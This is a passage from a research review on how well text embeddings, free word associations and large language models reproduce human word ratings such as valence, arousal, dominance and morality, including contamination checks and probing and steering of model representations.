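The lead for bodily action may be inflated, because the behaviour sources include ratings of how strongly people experience a thing through the hands, legs or mouth, and psychNorms includes the same ratings among its norms. Unless the researchers excluded those cases, a probe would have been predicting some norms from themselves. The researchers call the other leads conservative, because text sources cover more words and so give a probe more examples to learn from. But the additional words may also be harder to predict, which would favour the behaviour sources. They are probably rarer than the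 cue words in association studies, which people chose partly because they are common.

The brain sources predicted almost nothing, with a median R² of −0.04, slightly worse than guessing the average. This isn't evidence that the brain lacks such information. Some of these sources have nearly as many readings per word as there are words with ratings, so a probe is unlikely to find a pattern. The recordings also come from people processing whole sentences, so researchers had to estimate the response to each word with crude rules, such as assuming that the signal in a brain scan appears four seconds after the word.

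### Adding associations, or adding more text

The main test compared text vectors joined end to end with association vectors against two sets of text vectors joined the same way. The researchers used the best association vectors and the two best sets of text vectors, which were word2vec vectors from Google News and fastText vectors from Common Crawl. They kept only the words that all the sources shared, so every probe for a given norm had the same training words and the same test words.

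Adding any second source to text could increase the variance explained, so the control is a pair of text sources. The table shows how much more variance text and associations explained together than the two text sources did. Negative numbers mean the two text sources explained more.

| Norm category | Median difference in R² |
|---|---|
| Dominance | 0.08 |
| Arousal | 0.07 |
| Valence | 0.05 |
| Specific emotions | 0.04 |
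| Goals and needs | 0.04 |
| Bodily action | 0.03 |
| Social and moral relevance | 0.03 |
| Age at which people learn the word | −0.04 |
| Familiarity | −0.04 |
| Frequency | −0.04 |
| Variety of contexts a word appears in | −0.04 |
| Speed and accuracy in recognising the written word | −0.06 |

All twelve differences are statistically significant at the 5% level, whereas chance would produce one or two such results across the 27 categories. The test treats each norm as independent evidence, although norms in the same category often rate many of the same words. Text with associations had the higher median in 11 of the 27 categories, so a second text source was at least as useful in the other 16.

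Word associations had the advantage over text in every category listed for affect, and in the categories for goals, bodily action, and social and moral relevance. Text had the advantage mostly in categories about how often and where people encounter a word, information one would expect a large text collection to supply.

It also helps answer the objection that associations predict ratings only because both are human responses. Recognition times and judgements of familiarity and of the age at which people learn a word also come from people. If a shared human origin were enough, associations should have helped more than text in those categories too. This does not answer the narrower objection that a quick feeling guides both associations and affective ratings in particular.

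### How large are the gains?

An increase of 0.08 is small on a scale that runs to 1, but noise in the ratings keeps the highest achievable score below 1. If the norms were as reliable as Warriner and colleagues' English ones, the advantage would be about 10% of the predictable variance for dominance and arousal, and about 5% for valence. These shares are modest, but not trivial given that the word associations are several orders of magnitude smaller than the text collections.

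Text vectors already predicted many of the same properties well. Hussain and colleagues note that valence, dominance, and social and moral relevance were among the categories that sources in general predicted best. The associations therefore improved predictions of properties that the text vectors already represented, and did not reveal a dimension that text lacks.

Comparing these results with the earlier English ones suggests that much of the old gap came from small text collections or weak methods. On Warriner and colleagues' valence ratings, associations had explained about 26 percentage points more of the variance than word2vec vectors did. In psychNorms, the best behaviour source led the best text source by 7 points. The gap fell from 25 points to 8 for arousal, but only from 20 to 15 for dominance. These comparisons are rough because the studies differ in their words, norms and prediction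 methods. Still, if text simply lacked information about valence, better text vectors and probes should not have closed so much of the gap.

Part of the remaining advantage could also come from errors cancelling when sources are combined, because the two text sources probably share more errors with each other than with associations. In the earlier calculation, that alone produced a lead of six points, about as large as the leads here. It would not explain why adding text helped more for familiarity and frequency, but differences in accuracy might. Associations predict a word's valence well but its frequency poorly, and adding a more accurate source helps more. Associations may therefore contain information about affect that text lacks, or they may measure the same information with less error.

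### Which dominance, and how much morality?

The categories combine norms that measure different things. Dominance shows the largest gain in the study, but Hussain and colleagues describe it as the degree to which a word can be controlled, which matches neither of the two English dominance norms. The median over the category therefore can't show whether associations add information about felt control, the power of the thing named, or both.

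The social and moral category also combines socialness with moral relevance, so its median could improve by 0.03 even if associations added nothing about morality. The study is therefore weak evidence that text misses moral meaning in particular.

The result for goals and needs probably depends on a small set of words. Binder and colleagues' ratings, which are part of psychNorms, include properties of this kind but cover only 535 words. Turton and colleagues found that on those words, a penalised weighted sum recovered less than half the variance that a neural network recovered from the same text vectors. Text vectors could therefore contain more information about goals than Hussain and colleagues found with a linear probe. The same is true of associations, and nobody knows which of the two a more flexible probe would help more.

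### The same comparison in German

Aeschbach and colleagues carried out a smaller comparison in German. Volunteers did the free-association task on a public website between 2012 and 2025. After excluding unreliable participants and correcting spelling, they had 868,814 responses to 5,877 cues from about 22,000 people. Each cue had responses from exactly 55 people, compared with about 100 in the English and Dutch collections.

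They compressed these associations to vectors of 300 numbers, the same length as German fastText vectors, and used penalised linear probes to predict nine German norms. Valence and arousal each had two norms from different studies. The others were dominance, potency, concreteness, how easily people can picture a word, and the age at which they learned it. Most of the norms covered about 1,000 words. They trained the probes on 80% of the words and tested them on the other 20%.

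| Vectors | Average R² | Lowest and highest norm |
|---|---|---|
| Associations | 0.60 | 0.40 and 0.76 |
| fastText | 0.67 | 0.50 and 0.82 |
| Both together | 0.72 | 0.55 and 0.85 |

In German, associations did worse than text on average. Aeschbach and colleagues attribute this to a few norms, above all concreteness and the age at which people learn a word. Text also predicted the age of learning much better in English. Their explanation suggests that the German gap was smaller for affect, but associations still lacked the clear overall lead they had in the older Dutch comparison. This may be because the German association data are thinner, or because the German fastText vectors come from a far larger text collection than the Dutch text vectors did.

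The combined vectors did better than either source alone on every norm. The researchers take this as a further sign that associations contain information that the text vectors do not encode. This evidence is weaker than the English evidence, because they did not test fastText combined with a second set of text vectors. The average improvement of 0.05 could easily come from the two sources' errors partly cancelling out.

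Adding word associations to text vectors improved the scores for every norm, which looks more like the general effect of adding a second measurement than a specific gain in affect. The score for the age at which people learn a word also rose, and in English a second text source helped more than associations did for that property.

The scores for individual norms are also imprecise. With about 200 test words, an R² near 0.67 is uncertain by roughly 0.07 in either direction, which is more than the average improvement. The differences between probes are somewhat less uncertain, because all three were tested on the same words, but the average over nine norms is a better guide than the result for any one of them.

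### A newer text model

Aeschbach and colleagues also tested BGE-M3, a multilingual model from 2024 that converts text into vectors and, unlike fastText, accounts for context. They used it only to predict how closely related people judge two words to be, not the norms. Across six sets of German judgements, the average correlations were 0.73 for the compressed association vectors, 0.52 for BGE-M3 and 0.49 for fastText.

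On these figures, a newer kind of model was hardly better than the old one. But the test was hard for text vectors for two reasons. Judging whether *dog* and *bone* are related is very close to saying what *dog* brings to mind, so associations should predict those judgments well. And the researchers used cosine similarity, which can be almost unaffected by a difference in valence that a probe would find easily.

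They also gave BGE-M3 each word in isolation. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, found that this is a poor way to extract information about words from such models. They used linear probes to predict 58 of the psychNorms norms from ten models, including BGE-M3 and language models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Presenting each word in a sentence rather than alone raised the median R² by about 0.11 and improved predictions for all 58 norms. Even putting the word after the fixed question "What is the meaning of the word" produced much of the benefit.

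That increase is larger than any advantage Hussain and colleagues found for associations over a second text source. The comparison is loose, since the 58 norms include word frequencies and recognition times as well as affect. Still, a test with isolated words could find an apparent gap between language models and associations that depends mainly on how the researcher obtained the vectors. Tikhomirova and Wulff did not include association vectors, so their study does not show how large the gap would be with better extraction.

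### Do associations still help a large language model?

Hussain and colleagues suggested that language models might represent some psychological dimensions more as people do if they were also trained on behaviour such as free associations. De Deyne, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Aligning large language models with human word associations for single-word semantic representation*. They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B on individual people's responses from Small World of Words, using the instructions that the participants had received. They tested it on cues it had not seen, including unpublished data that it could not have memorised.

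Fine-tuning typically moved people's most common response from the model's third choice to its first. The researchers then built a network of words from the fine-tuned model's associations. It predicted people's speed in recognising and reading out words almost as well as a network of human associations did, and much better than the untuned model did. Its predictions of similarity judgements were often the best of those compared.

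So human associations improved even a model trained on an enormous amount of text, though it is less clear what they added. Fine-tuning also moved the model toward the short, common and concrete responses that people prefer. It may have added new information about what words mean to people, or it may have changed which information already in the model affects the responses it produces to a single word. For example, an untuned model could represent *funeral* as sad and still respond with *ceremony*.

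The tests also covered word recognition, naming and similarity, but not ratings of affect or morality. To find out whether associations still add information about those ratings, researchers would need to repeat the psychNorms comparison with vectors extracted in context from a large language model. They would add association vectors to these and use a second language model as the control.

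## Can large language models reproduce the ratings?

Researchers can get a word rating from a language model by asking for one, without using a probe. By 2023, models' valence ratings correlated with people's at about 0.9, which was much higher than for early text vectors and about as high as for free associations. Agreement is lower for dominance, and for arousal it depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt.

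### Asking for a number

*Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) reused the arousal question from the human study as a prompt. The question defines arousal by how a word makes "you" feel and asks for a rating from 1 to 9. The researchers added only a request to answer with the number. They asked this question about thousands of words and correlated the answers with the human averages.

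A model may give *drizzle* and *toothache* the same whole-number rating but compute different probabilities for the possible answers. For *drizzle*, it might assign probabilities of 0.5 to the answer 2, 0.4 to 3 and 0.1 to 4, and for *toothache*, 0.6 to 2 and 0.4 to 1. The most probable answer is 2 for both words, but weighting each answer by its probability gives 2.6 for *drizzle* and 1.6 for *toothache*. Conde and colleagues used these weighted ratings because they generally matched people's ratings better than the single most probable answer. If a company does not reveal the probabilities, researchers can ask the same question several times with some randomness switched on and average the answers.

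When a model rates words in a list, earlier words can affect later ratings. The practical guide *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) recommends a new query for each word. To check a list for this effect, it suggests submitting the words in two different orders. If the two sets of ratings correlate below 0.96, the order is probably affecting them.

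When Xu and colleagues asked models how strongly "you" experience things through the senses, they got replies that the model had no body. They replaced "you" with "human beings", and did the same in the questions about arousal, valence and dominance. The questions were then about what people generally feel, not what the respondent feels. Mohammad did much the same when he told human raters to choose what most English speakers would say. The change suits a test of whether text contains the information in the ratings, since that test doesn't require the model to feel anything.

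Conde and colleagues kept the word "you" when they asked models about taste. People gave *lemon* an average of 4.45 out of 5, and GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, gave it 4.49. Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model from Google, gave it 0.01. Text about lemons often mentions their taste, so Gemma almost certainly had the information. It may have answered about itself, a program that cannot taste, because the question said "you".

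### Valence, arousal and dominance

Xu and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. They ran each model four times and averaged its answers. Their main source of affect ratings was the Glasgow norms, in which 829 people from the University of Glasgow community rated 5,553 words, with about 33 ratings per word. Dominance in these norms is the degree of control a word makes the rater feel.

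They then repeated the test with the norms of Warriner and colleagues. This lets us compare a model's agreement with people to the agreement between two groups of people. The figures are Spearman correlations.

| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with the Glasgow norms | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 with the Glasgow norms | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 with Warriner and colleagues' norms | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
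| GPT-4 with Warriner and colleagues' norms | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| The two human norms with each other | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4's two sets of ratings with each other | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

On valence, GPT-4 agreed with the Glasgow raters as closely as Warriner and colleagues' American raters did. GPT-3.5 did nearly as well, although it was trained only on text and GPT-4 was also trained on images. A model can therefore reach an agreement of 0.90 on valence without learning from images.

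However, GPT-3.5 had been fine-tuned on human judgements of its answers. Xu and colleagues reply that this stage of training penalises large departures from the original model, so the model's knowledge still comes mainly from text. That is plausible, but a small departure could still affect how a model answers questions about feelings. Xu and colleagues add that DeepSeek-V3, a model with published weights, performs comparably to GPT-4. But DeepSeek-V3's developers also trained it further after the text stage, so its performance doesn't show whether text alone is enough.

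The arousal results are harder to judge. GPT-4's ratings correlate with the Glasgow norms at 0.64, about as well as the two sets of human norms correlate with each other (0.62). But on Warriner and colleagues' norms, GPT-4's correlation fell to 0.43, and Gemini's fell from 0.66 to 0.15. One possible reason is that Warriner and colleagues originally put excited at 1 and calm at 9, which a model could read backwards, as some of their human raters seemed to do.

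On dominance, GPT-4's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.86 with each other but at no more than 0.67 with people's. Random error in GPT-4's ratings can't explain the gap, because it would have lowered the first correlation too. GPT-4 seems to have interpreted dominance consistently, but differently from the human raters. It may have rated how powerful the named thing is, whereas the human raters reported how much in control they felt. Comparing its ratings with Mohammad's dominance norm, which is closer to a measure of power, would test this.

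Xu and colleagues also compared each run of a model with individual people. For both valence and arousal, all four models agreed with a typical rater better than another rater did. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model could do so merely by lacking one person's quirks. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.25, each person's ratings correlate with the true average at √0.25, or 0.5. A program that gave the true average would then agree with any one person twice as well as another person does.

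In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on the ANEW words. They ran each model twenty times to simulate twenty participants. GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. The correlations for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust were between 0.89 and 0.93. Raters may find it easier to agree on how much fear a word conveys than on how exciting it is, since a wedding and a car crash can both be exciting.

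Earlier studies predicted the ratings of nearly the same words from text vectors and from free associations:

| | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Text vectors (latent semantic analysis, 12 million words) | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Free associations | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o's ratings | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The vector methods had an advantage because they averaged the human ratings of a word's neighbours, while GPT-4o's prompt contained no ratings. GPT-4o still did as well as the word associations. This suggests that most of the lead that associations once had over text for valence and arousal came from the small corpora and simple algorithms of the time. That conclusion depends on GPT-4o not having memorised the ANEW ratings, which have circulated since 1999.

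### The senses and the body

Xu and colleagues found much weaker agreement between models and people on sensory and motor ratings. They used the Lancaster norms, in which people rate how strongly they experience a thing through each of six senses and through actions of five body parts, and tested the 4,442 words that also appear in the Glasgow norms. They counted the dimensions on which a model agreed with individual people no worse than people agreed with each other. GPT-4 met this standard for all seven Glasgow properties in the study, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. GPT-3.5 met it for four of the Glasgow properties and none of the senses or body parts.

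GPT-4's scores only partly fit this contrast, which is often quoted as evidence that text conveys feelings but not physical experience. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions, compared with 0.64 for arousal. The comparison is not quite fair because people agree less about arousal, but it shows that there was already no clear divide between the two kinds of rating in 2023.

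Chlapanis and colleagues ran a newer test in 2026 on 21 models, using Troche, Crutch and Reilly's ratings of 751 nouns on 14 properties. A model rated its agreement with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion" from 1 to 7. The researchers ran each model ten times with the words in a different order and averaged the results. They grouped the 14 properties into five components:

| Component | Properties | Best model | Its correlation |
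|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Colour, taste or smell, touch, visual form, sound | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 |
| Motor | Self-motion | Gemma 3 12B | 0.69 |
| Internal | Emotion, polarity, morality, thought | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 |
| Social | Social | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.84 |
| Magnitude | Space, quantity, time | Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, correlating with the human ratings at 0.76 on average across all 14 properties. Chlapanis and colleagues compare this with a human ceiling of about 0.87, but that figure is the expected correlation between two panels of about 24 raters each, which is the reliability of the norm. A predictor with no noise of its own could reach roughly √0.87, or 0.93, so the model's gap to the ceiling is closer to 0.17 than to 0.11.

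Sensory ratings are no longer a weakness of language models in general, and performance on them depends strongly on model size. Google's Gemma 3 scored −0.09 with 4 billion parameters and 0.70 with 27 billion, while Meta's Llama 3.1 scored −0.16 with 8 billion and 0.73 with 70 billion. A model with no information about colour or taste should score about zero, so the negative scores suggest that the small models misinterpreted the question. Even if they didn't, a low sensory score from one model is poor evidence that text lacks sensory information.

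Size mattered less for the internal and social components. Llama scored 0.74 on the internal component with 8 billion parameters and 0.75 with 70 billion. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that recognising affective and social content does not require a large model. Gemma is a partial exception, since its score on the internal component rose from 0.59 to 0.76 between 4 and 12 billion parameters, then levelled off.

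Larger models were not reliably better on the motor component, and some of the strongest did badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12, while Gemma 3 12B, a far weaker model from the same company, scored 0.69. Gemma's score shows that a model can rate self-motion fairly well, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have interpreted the statement differently from the human raters. For instance, it may have rated whether a thing moves by itself, while the raters had their own movements in mind. The motor component has only one property, so a single ambiguous statement could account for the whole weakness. The component provides little evidence about bodily action in general, the part of agency that the Lancaster norms cover in more detail.

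The 751 nouns range from *apple* to *justice*, so a model could get a high correlation just by telling objects from ideas. Chlapanis and colleagues repeated the analysis on the more abstract half of the words to check this. The average correlation over all 21 models fell from 0.63 to 0.54, and the agreement expected between human panels fell from 0.87 to 0.75, so the models reached about 72% of human agreement in both cases. Abstract words were therefore no harder for the models than expected from the narrower range of their ratings.

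Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since this test, so 0.76 may no longer be the best result. But newer models don't always give better ratings. In their guide, Conde and colleagues report that GPT-4.5 gave worse estimates than the older and cheaper GPT-4o.

### How well do models rate morality?

Chlapanis and colleagues do not report morality separately. Their score of 0.79 for the internal component is an average over emotion, polarity, thought and morality, so it does not show how well models reproduce the morality ratings. The average would be 0.79 if all four correlations were 0.79, but also if the correlation were 0.61 for morality and 0.85 for each of the other three.

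Kriegmair and Wulff used the same morality ratings as one of 14 norms. They too report correlations with human ratings only as averages over all the norms, but they do show how much the models differ from each other on each norm. Ten models with published weights, ranging from 14 to 235 billion parameters, each rated 107,083 words five times on each norm, for a total of 74.9 million ratings.

They split each rating into parts:

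$$y_{ijk}=\mu+\tau_i+\beta_j+\iota_{ij}+\epsilon_{ijk}$$

Here *y* is the rating that model *j* gives word *i* on its *k*th attempt, and μ is the overall average. The consensus τ is how far the models as a group rate a word above or below that average. The bias β is how far one model's ratings are above or below the average in general. The deviation ι is the part of a rating specific to one model and one word, and the noise ε is the part that changes from one attempt to the next.

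Suppose two models rate two words for arousal, and each model's answers are averaged over many attempts to remove the noise. The numbers are invented:

| | *abduction* | *siesta* | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Model B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Word's average | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The consensus is +2.5 for *abduction* and −2.5 for *siesta*. Model A has a bias of +1, and model B has a bias of −1. The predicted rating for *abduction* from model A is therefore 5 + 2.5 + 1 = 8.5. Its actual rating was 9, so its deviation for that word is +0.5.

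On average over the 14 norms, consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance in the models' ratings, deviation for 16.9%, and bias and noise for the rest. Deviation was only 4.8% for valence, but 22.6% for arousal and 34.0% for how masculine or feminine a word is. The models' ratings thus largely agree on which words are pleasant but differ much more on which are exciting.

The way Kriegmair and Wulff asked the questions may have widened this difference. For valence, each model rated how positive and how negative a word was on separate scales from 0 to 3, and they subtracted one rating from the other. Most models will presumably give a neutral word 0 on both scales, which leaves little room to disagree. For arousal, they used the old instructions, in which 1 meant excited. If a model reversed the scale, even for only some words, the error would raise the scores of calm words, lower those of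 exciting ones, and count as deviation in the analysis.

For morality, a substantial share of the variance was bias. Some models rate almost any word as connected to morality or rules, while others give high ratings to only a few. A researcher therefore could not mix one model's morality ratings with another's or with people's. Bias does not affect a model's correlation with people's ratings, which stays the same if the model adds a point to every word. A model with a large bias may therefore rank words by morality either well or badly.

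The deviations were systematic. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's deviations on one norm from deviations on the other 13, and the model's own deviations explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as another model's. Collecting more ratings from one model removes its noise but not these deviations, so averaging across several different models should bring the ratings closer to the consensus.

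Language models may agree with one another and still disagree with people. Averaged over the 14 norms, each model's correlation with human ratings was between 0.48 and 0.67, which corresponds to roughly 23% to 45% of the variance. This is well below the 0.9 that other studies found for valence. However, the norms also cover humour, gender, five senses and the age at which people learn a word, and the test excluded the leading commercial models, so the averages do not contradict the high figures for valence. They do show that it would be misleading to generalise from valence to ratings as a whole.

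### What a bad score means

Kriegmair and Wulff also compared two ways of getting a rating from the same model. Averaging five answers generated with some randomness matched human ratings better than using a single answer generated with none, for all ten models and all 14 norms. The correlation rose by an average of 0.03, which is too small to change any conclusion, but other choices have larger effects.

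In their guide, Conde and colleagues recommend defining the property in the prompt if the model might not understand it, and testing whether examples of words at each end of the scale help. Without examples, a model may give ratings only in a narrow range, such as 2 to 4 out of 5. Examples can also make the test easier, because they show something about how people rated those words. For some languages other than English, the researchers sometimes got better ratings by asking in English.

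Even a generally capable model can fail to reproduce human ratings of some word properties. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) reports that models' unaided ratings of how memorable words are were unrelated to how well people actually remembered them. After fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, the models' predictions generally aligned with the human data. In the guide's test case, familiarity, fine-tuning raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.8 to 0.9.

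An improvement from so few examples suggests that the model already had much of the relevant information but did not use it in its answers. The same could be true of arousal or dominance. A low score without fine-tuning therefore need not mean that the information is missing. However, a fine-tuned model does not show what can be learned from text alone, because it has also learned from human ratings, as a linear probe does.

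### Have the models already seen the norms?

A model's training text may include the published norms, a problem researchers call contamination. If that text included a table listing *jail* at 1.91, the model's low rating for *jail* would not be evidence of how people ordinarily use the word.

The guide by Conde and colleagues describes several ways to deal with the possibility that a model was trained on the norms. If a developer publishes the training data, researchers can search them for the norms. This is possible for very few models, including OLMo 3.1, one of the ten that Kriegmair and Wulff tested. For other models, researchers can collect new ratings, or use norms published after the model's training data were gathered. They can also test whether a model recognises or completes passages from the published norms.

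Martínez, Molero and colleagues took the second approach, collecting new ratings that the model could not have memorised because they did not exist when it was trained. According to the guide, they selected 100 words for valence and 100 for arousal and had about 20 people rate each set. The new ratings correlated with the model's at more than 0.9 for both properties.

The result is reassuring, but two features of the test weaken it. First, new ratings of old words don't exclude memorisation. The Glasgow and Warriner norms correlate at 0.93 for valence, so a model that simply recited one of them would predict fresh ratings of the same words very well. Only new ratings of words that have never appeared in a norm would rule this out. Second, the researchers chose words whose estimated ratings covered a wide range, which raises the correlation. If a model's ratings correlate with people's at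 *r* in the whole vocabulary, and the selected words are *u* times as spread out on the model's scale, the expected correlation is

$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

provided that the model's errors are equally large across the scale. With *r* at 0.7 and *u* at 2, this gives 0.89. The figure of 0.9 for arousal may therefore be compatible with much weaker agreement on ordinary words.

Xu and colleagues' results offer another check for memorisation. A model could exceed the human ceiling by memorising the norms, but should not if it has never seen them. On Warriner and colleagues' norms, that ceiling is about 0.95 for valence and 0.83 for arousal, and GPT-4 reached 0.88 and 0.43. Although those norms had been public for a decade and are among the most widely used, GPT-4 was evidently not reproducing their arousal ratings from memory. It could still have learned something from them, such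 as which words count as extreme, and a correlation below the ceiling can't rule that out.

Direct tests of memorisation are difficult to interpret without a control. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) used one such test on descriptions of places. A model saw four versions of a text and had to pick the one that had appeared word for word in a published dataset. One model picked correctly for 38.5% of the texts, compared with 25% expected from guessing. But it also picked the unaltered version for 31.0% of 200 similar descriptions that the researchers had written and never published. The difference between 38.5% and 31.0% was not statistically significant. Most of the model's apparent memory came from some feature of the wording that made unaltered text look more natural.

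The evidence of contamination is stronger for psychological questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including one on moral foundations. The models had to fill in the most informative word after it was removed from each item. They succeeded on 39% of items on average, and GPT-5 succeeded on 79%. The models also had to write out items given only the questionnaire's name and the item number. GPT-5's versions were clearly closer to the originals than a general definition of the trait was, but the average model's versions were not.

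Han and colleagues also count it as contamination when a model can identify which trait an item measures, and most models did this almost perfectly. This is weak evidence, because anyone who understands English can guess that an item about being reserved measures extraversion. The missing-word test is more convincing, though good guessing will also account for some of the correct answers.

A questionnaire has a few dozen sentences, which other texts often quote in full. A word norm is a table of thousands of numbers that people rarely repeat outside the original file, so it should be harder to memorise. The equivalent of Han and colleagues' test would be to ask a model for each word's published average to two decimal places. A good control would be a second table with plausible but false decimals, to check whether the model picks the real ones more often.

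Contamination may explain part of the agreement on ANEW and on the morality ratings (public since 2017), but it probably doesn't explain all of it. If models had memorized the tables, they should do about equally well on valence and arousal, which appear side by side in the same files. Instead, most models do much better on valence, on which people also agree more.

### Averages without the disagreement

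People who rate the same word often give very different numbers. Ogg and colleagues compared this spread with the spread across twenty runs of each model. The models' ratings varied less than people's in every comparison, even though the researchers had turned on randomness and told the models to use the full scale.

Twenty runs of one model are closer to one person answering twenty times than to twenty people. Every run uses the same parameters, so the answers differ only through random sampling of likely tokens. Conde and colleagues suggest in their guide that a single answer from a model may correspond to an average over many people, and say it is unclear whether models can capture individual differences at all.

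Content filters and model refusals probably remove some of the words people disagree on most, such as swear words and sexual terms. Ogg and colleagues dropped any item that triggered a model's content filter, and Xu and colleagues left out ratings that a model declined to give. A high correlation between a model's ratings and human ratings may therefore not cover some of the most emotional words.

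## Are these dimensions represented inside language models?

Researchers have found valence in the internal vectors of many language models, including some trained only to predict text. They have also found arousal, but it is harder to recover. There is much less evidence on power, agency and morality.

A language model has a vector for each token, called a token embedding, that is the same in every sentence, as in word2vec. Each layer also computes vectors, called activations, from the surrounding text.

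### Directions between opposites

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) compared token embeddings with word ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. Respondents rated words on scales between opposites, such as kind and cruel or foolish and wise, as in Osgood's semantic differential. About 24 people rated each word on each scale. The researchers kept 28 scales and the 301 words that were single tokens in the models they tested.

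They represented each scale by ten pairs of opposites with similar meanings. For the scale from bad to good, these might include *good* and *bad*, and *great* and *awful*. They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, scaled the difference to length 1 so that every pair counted equally, and averaged the ten results:

$$d=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{a_j^{+}-a_j^{-}}{\lVert a_j^{+}-a_j^{-}\rVert}$$

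A word's score on the scale is the cosine between its embedding and *d*. No human ratings go into *d*, so unlike a linear probe, this method cannot learn from them.

In three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, the scores' correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale, and they were somewhat lower in Llama and Qwen models. These figures probably understate what the embeddings contain, because directions between hand-picked words also did worse than other methods in the older studies of text and association vectors. But the Gemma models had been instruction-tuned, so the result does not show what text alone can provide.

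RoBERTa, an early language model, offers cleaner evidence because it was trained only to fill in missing words. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted its 50,265 token embeddings into 200 clusters without using any ratings, then looked up Warriner and colleagues' valence ratings for the words in each cluster. In 27 clusters, the ratings differed so much from those of the whole vocabulary that a random set of words would differ as much fewer than five times in 100,000. In one cluster, which contains *horrible*, *disgusting* and *ridiculous*, about 79% of the rated words score below 4 for valence, compared with 18% of all rated words.

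The antonym problem also appears in another cluster, which groups *frustration* and *sadness* with *excitement*. These words all describe emotions but differ in pleasantness.

### Three dimensions, but not quite Osgood's

People who rate something as soft also tend to rate it as kind. Kozlowski and colleagues found that the directions in the embeddings overlap in much the same way. Across pairs, the cosine between two directions correlated at 0.76 with the correlation between the same two scales in the survey. When the researchers transformed the vectors to remove these overlaps, agreement with the human ratings fell by about 20%, so the overlaps seem to be part of what the model learned about the words.

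The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which, like factor analysis, finds a few dimensions that summarise many scales. The first three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance in the models' scores. If the 28 scales had been unrelated, three components would have accounted for about 11%. The table shows the words at the two ends of each component.

| | People's ratings | Gemma 3 embeddings |
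|---|---|---|
| First component | Bad to good: *fraud*, *thief* / *graceful*, *peace* | Bad to good |
| Second component | Weak to powerful: *lazy*, *soft* / *sword*, *army* | Dull to vivid: *plain*, *slow*, *base* / *spicy*, *fiery*, *charming* |
| Third component | Still to active: *plain*, *chair*, *box* / *tornado*, *child*, *puppies* | Calm to active: *calm*, *slow* / *rapid*, *danger* |

The models' evaluation component closely matches the one from people's ratings, and the activity component roughly matches, but the models' second component is vividness instead of potency. Dominance derives from potency, so embeddings may represent power less prominently than people's ratings do. The choice of scales cannot explain the difference, because people's ratings on the same 28 scales did produce a component for power. However, the first three components are only the patterns that account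 for the most variance, so the embeddings could still separate *army* from *lazy* along another direction.

In a follow-up, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied activations instead of embeddings. They gave Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters four simple prompts about each of 360 words, such as a request to define the word. They then averaged the activations from a layer partway through the model. As before, they built directions from opposites, and they compared the words' scores along these directions with human ratings on 32 scales, none of which the prompts mentioned.

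The correlations now ranged from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8, so the best scales did better than in the embeddings. The larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one. The first three components accounted for more than 70% of the variance in the words' scores.

Evaluation was again the first component in both people and models, while the second and third matched less well. But when the researchers recombined the three components, the three-dimensional space from the models closely matched the one from the survey. Power may therefore be present in the activations as a mixture of components. This evidence is weaker than a direct match, because the method picks the combinations that agree best, so it would find some agreement even between unrelated data.

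### Moving a word along a scale

A correlation shows that a vector contains information, but later layers might not use it. To test this, Kozlowski and colleagues changed a word's embedding and checked whether the model's answers changed. They measured whether the model associated a word such as *winter* more with *kind* or with *cruel* by comparing the probabilities of the two answers. If the model gave *kind* a probability of 0.06 and *cruel* 0.04, with the rest going to other tokens, the kindness score would be 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04), or 0.6.

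They then moved the embedding of *winter* towards *beautiful* by 35% of its length, restored its original length, and asked the question about kindness again. The model now associated *winter* more with *kind*, although they had not directly moved the embedding along that scale.

Some of this spillover follows from geometry. If the directions for beauty and kindness have a cosine of 0.3, moving a word 0.35 units towards *beautiful* also moves it 0.35 × 0.3, or about 0.1 units, towards *kind*. In the experiment, the model's answers also changed, and across all pairs of scales the change grew with the cosine between the directions. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, the change averaged about ten percentage points.

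Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same pattern by steering the models, that is, by changing their activations. They changed only the activations for the word itself, not those at the point where the model produces its answer, so they were not simply forcing a particular reply. The effects were about ten times smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the small one, even on the scale being steered. The large model therefore seems less responsive to steering in general, and its smaller spillovers onto other scales do not show that it represents the scales more separately.

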